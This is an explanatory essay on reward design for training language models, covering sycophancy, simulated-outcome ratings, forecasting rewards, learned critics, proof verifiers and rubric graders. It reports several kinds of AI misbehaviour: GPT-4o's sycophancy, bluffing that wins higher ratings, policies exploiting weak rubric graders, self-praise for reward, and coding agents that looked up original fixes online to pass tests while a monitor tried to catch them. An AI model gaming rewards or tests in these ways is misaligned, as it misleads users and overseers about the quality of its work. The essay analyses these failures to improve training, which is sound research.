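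The case fits the failure of a surrogate quite well, because users can give a thumbs-up to a useful answer or to flattery that doesn't help them. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledges that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates these effects, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

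Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. These measures were also short-term, so they looked good. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. By contrast, Spotify's trial could catch a misleading early signal because it measured the later outcome.

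### Ratings after simulated consequences

OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but measuring that again means waiting. *RLHS* (2025) tries to avoid the wait by simulating what happens after a user follows the model's advice. Evaluators see the simulated outcome before they rate the answer, and the model trains on these ratings.

Suppose a shopper needs a waterproof camera and the assistant doesn't know whether a certain camera is waterproof. If the assistant confidently says yes, the shopper gives it 5 out of 5. If it admits that it doesn't know, it gets a 3. Immediate ratings reward the bluff. Now suppose the shopper rates the assistant after a simulated purchase and gives it a 1 if the camera breaks in the rain. If 40% of such cameras are waterproof, bluffing earns an average of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, which is less than the 3 for admitting ignorance.

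*RLHS* tested its method on three tasks in which a model advises a user, and ran experiments with people. Users' choices turned out significantly better for them with this method than with standard RLHF on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. The paper also found some evidence that the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training.

The simulation has to include the consequences that matter. This is fairly easy for advice about a camera, because the simulator can use the product's real specifications. It is much harder for advice about a career or a marriage, where the simulator may be wrong in the same ways as the model. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages. A model could also learn to exploit errors in the simulator, as other models have learned to exploit faulty verifiers.

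### Training on questions that are already settled

In forecasting, a developer can also avoid the wait by using a question from last year. The model gets only the information available before the answer was known, and the developer can score its forecast immediately. The usual score is the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, so the reward is the negative of this score.

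One outcome says little about whether a forecast of 70% was right, but the Brier score still rewards honest probabilities on average. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best choice is p = q. For an event with a 70% chance, forecasting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 50% and 0.30 for forecasting 100%.

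GRPO's usual normalization can undo this. Suppose a group contains two forecasts for that event, 60% and 90%. The 60% forecast has the better expected score (0.22 compared with 0.25, where lower is better). But when the rewards are divided by their standard deviation, whichever forecast scores better on the actual outcome always gets +1 and the other gets −1. The event happens 70% of the time, so the 90% forecast averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training makes the model overconfident. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this, because the rare but large penalties for overconfidence keep their full size.

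In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on relevant news headlines and questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. They also added synthetic questions. The model matched or beat OpenAI's o1 in accuracy and gave better-calibrated probabilities. In simulated bets on the prediction market Polymarket, it earned an estimated return of over 10%, although a simulation may not capture how real bets would move prices.

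*FutureWorld* (2026) reports that Turtel and colleagues trained their model on about 110,000 questions, and that a later project used only about 10,000 to train a 120-billion-parameter model with a Brier reward. Both used questions that had already been settled. Turtel and colleagues also gave their model the background information, so it never learned to look for evidence.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions and let it search the web during training. The model, which uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.5, which was no longer Anthropic's strongest model by then, scored 0.256 at about 20 times the cost. The 0.002 difference was measured on 265 questions. If the two models' scores on a question typically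 differed by 0.1, the standard error would be about 0.006, so the result is better evidence that the small model performed about as well as Opus 4.5 than that it performed better.

Leaked answers are the main risk. The model's pre-training data may describe the event, or a search may return an old article updated after the event. Afifi and colleagues use several layers of filters to restrict searches to information published before each question's cutoff. Still, if just 1% of questions leaked their answers and the model got a perfect score on those, its average score would improve by about 0.0025, which is more than its lead over Claude. Leaks during training could be worse, because the model would get its highest rewards for finding leaked answers, which wouldn't help it predict events that haven't happened yet.

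*FutureWorld* avoids this problem by training on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, but the learner again has to wait for the outcomes. Developers can also train on market prices instead of outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses prices as its best estimate of the true probability when it doesn't use real outcomes. A price of 70 cents is available immediately and is less noisy than a single yes-or-no outcome. But a model rewarded for matching the price would also learn the market's mistakes, so this signal alone couldn't teach it to beat the market.

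Settled questions work so well because a private forecast doesn't usually affect what it predicts, so any forecast the model makes can be scored against the recorded outcome. Most other decisions can't be scored this way. A hospital's records show only how patients did on the drugs they received, so a learner that recommends a different treatment can't look up how it would have worked.

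## Can a learned critic supply the missing feedback?

Settled forecasting questions have recorded outcomes, but new attempts at most other tasks don't. A *learned critic* is a trained model that predicts or scores the outcome so that the learner doesn't have to observe it.

Suppose a coding agent finds the source of a bug, edits the wrong file and submits its work. A *value function* might lower its forecast of success from 60% to 20% after the edit. A *process reward model* would give the edit itself a low score. A *generative verifier* would read the finished program and explain why the bug remains. A *rubric grader* would also assess the finished program, but against a list of criteria.

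| | Value function | Process reward model | Generative verifier or rubric grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | An unfinished attempt | One step and its context | The finished work |
| What it learns from | Final results of past attempts | Labels for single steps | Graded examples, or only written instructions |
| What the learner gets | A forecast, so a step earns credit by raising it | A score for each step | A grade, usually with reasons |
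| How it typically fails | Forecasts go wrong, especially when the policy changes | Some steps look good without helping | Convincing errors pass, as do faults that no criterion covers |

### Why many developers dropped the value function

GRPO uses a group average instead of PPO's value function, which is a second large network. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) mainly uses GRPO in its experiments to avoid that extra network and to have one less variable to analyze. Neither reason shows that a value network's predictions are useless, and AlphaZero relied heavily on its own.

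Value functions proved hard to train on long reasoning tasks. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that under the usual PPO setup, scores on these tasks fell as soon as training began and the model's answers became much shorter.

Part of the problem was that developers often start the value network as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to grade complete answers, while a value network has to forecast the result of incomplete ones. *VAPO* (2025) therefore trains the value network by itself until its forecasts are reasonably accurate before changing the policy.

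The other problem was the length of the answers. PPO's corrections use the same λ as eligibility traces, so with λ = 0.95, a reward that comes 1,000 tokens later keeps about 5 × 10⁻²³ of its weight. *VAPO* sets λ to 1 for the value network, which then learns from the actual final result, and calculates the policy's corrections separately. These remedies suggest that the collapse came from how developers trained value networks. They still require a second network, though, and avoiding one was a main reason to switch to GRPO.

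### Dividing a reward model's score among tokens

A reward model fitted to human comparisons gives one score for a whole answer. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides this score among the tokens without training another critic. It divides the score using the reward model's *attention weights*, which control how much each token contributes to the model's calculation. If an answer scores 8, a token with 10% of the attention gets 0.8. The shares add up to 1, so every answer keeps its total reward and the best policy stays the same.

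The table shows the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Divided by attention | Divided equally | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 7.21 ± 0.39 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.03 ± 0.13 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 5.78 ± 0.14 |

In dialogue, splitting the reward equally achieved 86% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from giving rewards earlier rather than from knowing which words mattered. Attention made a clear difference only for film reviews. When Chan and colleagues forced the reviews to be longer, training with a single final reward often became unstable, while every version that split the reward stayed stable.

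Attention weights are never negative, so all the tokens in an answer get rewards with the same sign. If a good answer contains one false sentence, training rewards that sentence too, perhaps more than the others if the reward model gave it large attention weights. Chan and colleagues also warn that more efficient training could make a policy exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner.

### Predicting test results for coding agents

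In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from an unfinished attempt whether a coding agent would pass the tests. Their method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), uses a rubric in place of a value function. A language model writes criteria for the task and the current stage, such as whether the agent has reproduced the bug. A judge then scores several unfinished attempts on the same criteria and cites evidence for each score. CER only compares attempts at the same task, so the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities.

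In one experiment, CER guided a search on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified by continuing the more promising attempts. Its criteria were based on lessons from other problems whose test results were known. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with eight attempts.

| How the final attempt was chosen | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6 | 64.5 |
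| OpenHands Critic, at four cutoffs | 57.8–60.4 | 63.4–64.6 |
| SWE-RM | 61.6 | 67.6 |
| Best rubric for finished attempts | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| CER with a 60-step budget | 67.6 | 71.4 |
| Perfect choice | 76.2 | 78.6 |

OpenHands Critic, a value function trained on other agents' attempts, did little better than chance on these two models. SWE-RM, which grades finished attempts, was trained mainly on attempts by a third model, Qwen 3 Coder. Yao and colleagues note that SWE-RM trailed CER by 6.0 points on Nemotron and 3.8 on Qwen, which fits the idea that critics get worse when the policy changes. However, SWE-RM beat random choice by almost the same amount on both models (3.0 and 3.1 points), so its results are weak evidence for that idea. OpenHands Critic's poor results are more suggestive, but the experiment didn't test it on the agents it had learned from, so the changed policy may not be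 the only cause.

In another experiment, CER replaced the tests as the training reward for Qwen 3.5 9B. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote criteria for each problem by comparing old attempts that passed with others that failed. During training, the agent stopped after 40 steps and a judge scored its work so far. The trained model solved 51.6% of held-out problems, compared with 49.7% after training on full attempts and test results, and 44.5% before training. CER also used 52.7% fewer tokens during training. The error margins of about 1 point account only for variation in the evaluation, so differences between training runs could explain CER's lead.

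When two attempts had different test results, the judge ranked them correctly only 60.9% of the time during training, versus 72.9% on held-out pairs of older attempts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but Yao and colleagues note that the policy moved away from the older attempts as it learned.

This weak signal may have been enough partly because it was available more often. Training on test results discarded 34.3% of groups because every attempt in them got the same reward, whereas training with the judge discarded only 9.9%. A policy can also learn from a judge that is right more often than wrong, as it can from a noisy verifier, provided it can't learn to exploit the judge's errors.

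CER still depends on late outcomes, because the older attempts must be finished and tested first. In preliminary experiments, a weaker model wrote criteria without test results for the same problem, and these gave only a weak training signal.

### Scoring each step

In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jonathan Uesato compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each step of school maths problems. Both led to similar accuracy, but with feedback on steps, fewer of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. In 2023, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* used harder problems and found that a critic trained on human labels for each step was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers.

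Labelling every step by hand is expensive. Developers can instead run several continuations from a step and count how many succeed, but Yao and colleagues consider this impractical for long coding tasks. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model to label the steps. They sampled different next actions at points in successful coding attempts, ran each one and had GPT-5.6 grade the results. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic on about 30,000 graded actions.

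This critic scores the coding agent's next action and asks for alternatives if the score is low, which happened at about 3.5% of steps. It isn't used to train the agent. MiniMax-M2.7 solved 77.2% of SWE-bench Verified with the critic, up from 75.5%, at 9% higher cost. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 72.6% to 74.3%, even though the critic had never trained on its actions. Both gains are about 1.7 points, and the four solve rates have reported margins of 0.5 to 1.4 points. The costs exclude the small critic, which Zou and colleagues treat as free to run.

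An untrained version of the critic already raised MiniMax-M2.7's solve rate to 76.9%, so training mostly reduced how often the critic requested alternatives. MiniMax-M2.7 did no better when it compared its own options at every step, solving 75.3% of the problems at more than three times the cost.

In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent using step scores that it produced itself. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of its progress. A positive assessment adds 0.1 to the reward, and a negative one subtracts 0.1.

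An agent rewarded for its own assessments could exploit the reward by praising itself. In ALFWorld, a household benchmark with a limit of 50 steps, constant praise would earn up to 5 points, compared with 1 for completing the task. Wang and colleagues therefore give no reward for the assessments at first, phase it in after 40 training steps and withdraw it by training step 80.

Qwen3-4B succeeded on 86.7% of ALFWorld tasks with ordinary GRPO, 91.4% when it wrote assessments without earning a reward for them, and 96.9% with the full method. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, the figures were 71.9%, 77.3% and 78.1%. Writing an assessment before acting therefore accounted for nearly half of the gain on ALFWorld and most of it on WebShop.

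### A proof verifier and a second model to check it

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A proof often has no final answer to compare, so a judge can't check it by committing to its own answer first. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to read the proof instead. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatal flaws. The verifier describes any problems it finds and gives its own score, s′. If the experts' score is s, it earns

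1 − |s′ − s|

The verifier can earn this reward in full by correctly scoring a flawed proof as 0.5 while reporting a flaw that doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier* on experts' grades of the verifier's analyses. It checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score, and its grade multiplies the verifier's reward. The average quality of the analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the verifier was trained to earn high grades from the meta-verifier, those grades may overstate the improvement.

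The verifier then provided the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also assesses its own proof, and its total reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-assessment. If the meta-verifier fully accepts the written analysis, the possible rewards include:

- 1 for a correct proof that the model recognizes as correct
- 0.24 for a fatally flawed proof that the model admits is flawed
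- 0 for a fatally flawed proof that the model calls perfect

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check any flaws it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a real flaw, the proof got a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

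Repeating the analysis helps only with flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If it detects a certain flaw 20% of the time, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is less than one in a million. If it never detects the flaw, all 64 will miss it, and the verifier's next training set will include a flawed proof labelled as perfect.

In tests with extensive search, experts judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the solved problems had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks, so passing them was a good sign that a proof was correct on these contests. However, the contests contain few problems, and experts agree on what counts as a valid proof.

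### Rubric rewards in medicine and science

Rubrics allow similar grading of questions without one right answer. A rubric for medical advice might give points for naming the likely cause, listing warning signs and recommending a follow-up visit. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether models learn to exploit such graders. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the grades. The researchers measured how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that the training grader had newly marked as satisfied.

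| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak grader erred mostly by giving credit for partly met requirements, claims the answer only implied, and text on roughly the right topic. The mix of errors barely changed during training, so the model was triggering the same kinds of error more often, not finding new ones. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger grader kept improving.

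However, the stronger grader couldn't fix gaps in the rubric. Language-model judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but those that compared answers without it preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more points but was less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, and many rewarded including certain content, so a longer answer could gain points, while adding a false claim might not lower the score. Since all the judges were language models, the result shows a conflict between two ways of grading more than it shows what doctors or patients would prefer.

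Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect stalled progress without the panel. They show the model the rubric, let it write an answer, and measure how likely it would have been to write that answer without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In each of the four main runs, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak grader's score kept rising until near the end.

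Several other projects try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to the policy's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each step, so the rubric varies during training. None of these methods can reward a quality that nobody thought to include in the rubric.

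### Does every fixed reward stop working?

Alibaba's Qwen team makes a stronger claim in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". The team argues that every check on a coding agent is only a stand-in for what the user wants, and that a stronger agent will find the difference. It tested four sources of feedback:

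| Task | Source of feedback | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | Tests and a monitor for cheating | 40.2% → 60.5% solved without detected cheating |
| Building web pages | A judge that operates the page in a browser | Human evaluation score of 78 → 84 |
| Everyday programming | Engineers' replies to an assistant | 54.2% → 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Writing whole projects | An agent that inspects and tests the code | Benchmark score of 11.4 → 23.5 |

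The software experiment is the best evidence for the claim. Some agents looked up the original fix online instead of solving the problem. In the run without a monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training while the share of honest solutions fell sharply. The monitor penalized a list of known tricks, and the team regularly had another model review recent attempts and add new tricks. Cheating that passed the tests fell from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%.

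But the experiment compared an updated monitor only with no monitor, not with one that used a fixed list, so it can't show that the updates were necessary. The monitor also determined which solutions counted as honest, so any trick it missed would have counted as honest and made the result look better.

The other three experiments hardly test the claim:

- For web pages, models learned to write longer and longer code to impress judges that relied on source code or fixed screenshots. The judge that operated the page avoided this problem and led to better test scores. That favors a better judge, not a judge that changes.
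- The engineers' replies came from past conversations. They gave the model a fixed set of examples, about 536,000 labelled exchanges, and the team didn't test whether this feedback became less useful as the model improved.
- For whole projects, most of the gain came from training on any examples at all. Random examples raised the score to 21.6, the same number chosen by the evaluating agent raised it to 23.5, and the full unfiltered set, about twice as large, raised it to 24.8. *The Verification Horizon* leaves updating this agent alongside the policy to future work.

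The claim is too strong as a general rule. The rules of chess never changed while AlphaZero went from random play to beating Stockfish. The Qwen team could reply that those rules define success, whereas tests and rubrics only approximate it. But even an imperfect grader doesn't have to get steadily worse. Mahmoud and colleagues found no rise in exploitation with their stronger grader, and exploitation of the weak one grew by about the same amount for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These runs were short and the models fairly small, so a much stronger policy might still find flaws that these models missed.

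A fixed reward will probably fail under enough training if it has a flaw that the policy can find and reuse. Updating the reward helps only if the update adds information about that flaw. If the model that reviews the attempts has the same blind spot as the monitor, it will miss the exploit too, and the update won't correct it. Researchers could test this directly by training one policy with a fixed monitor and another with an updated one, then having people check a sample of the solutions that each monitor passed as honest.
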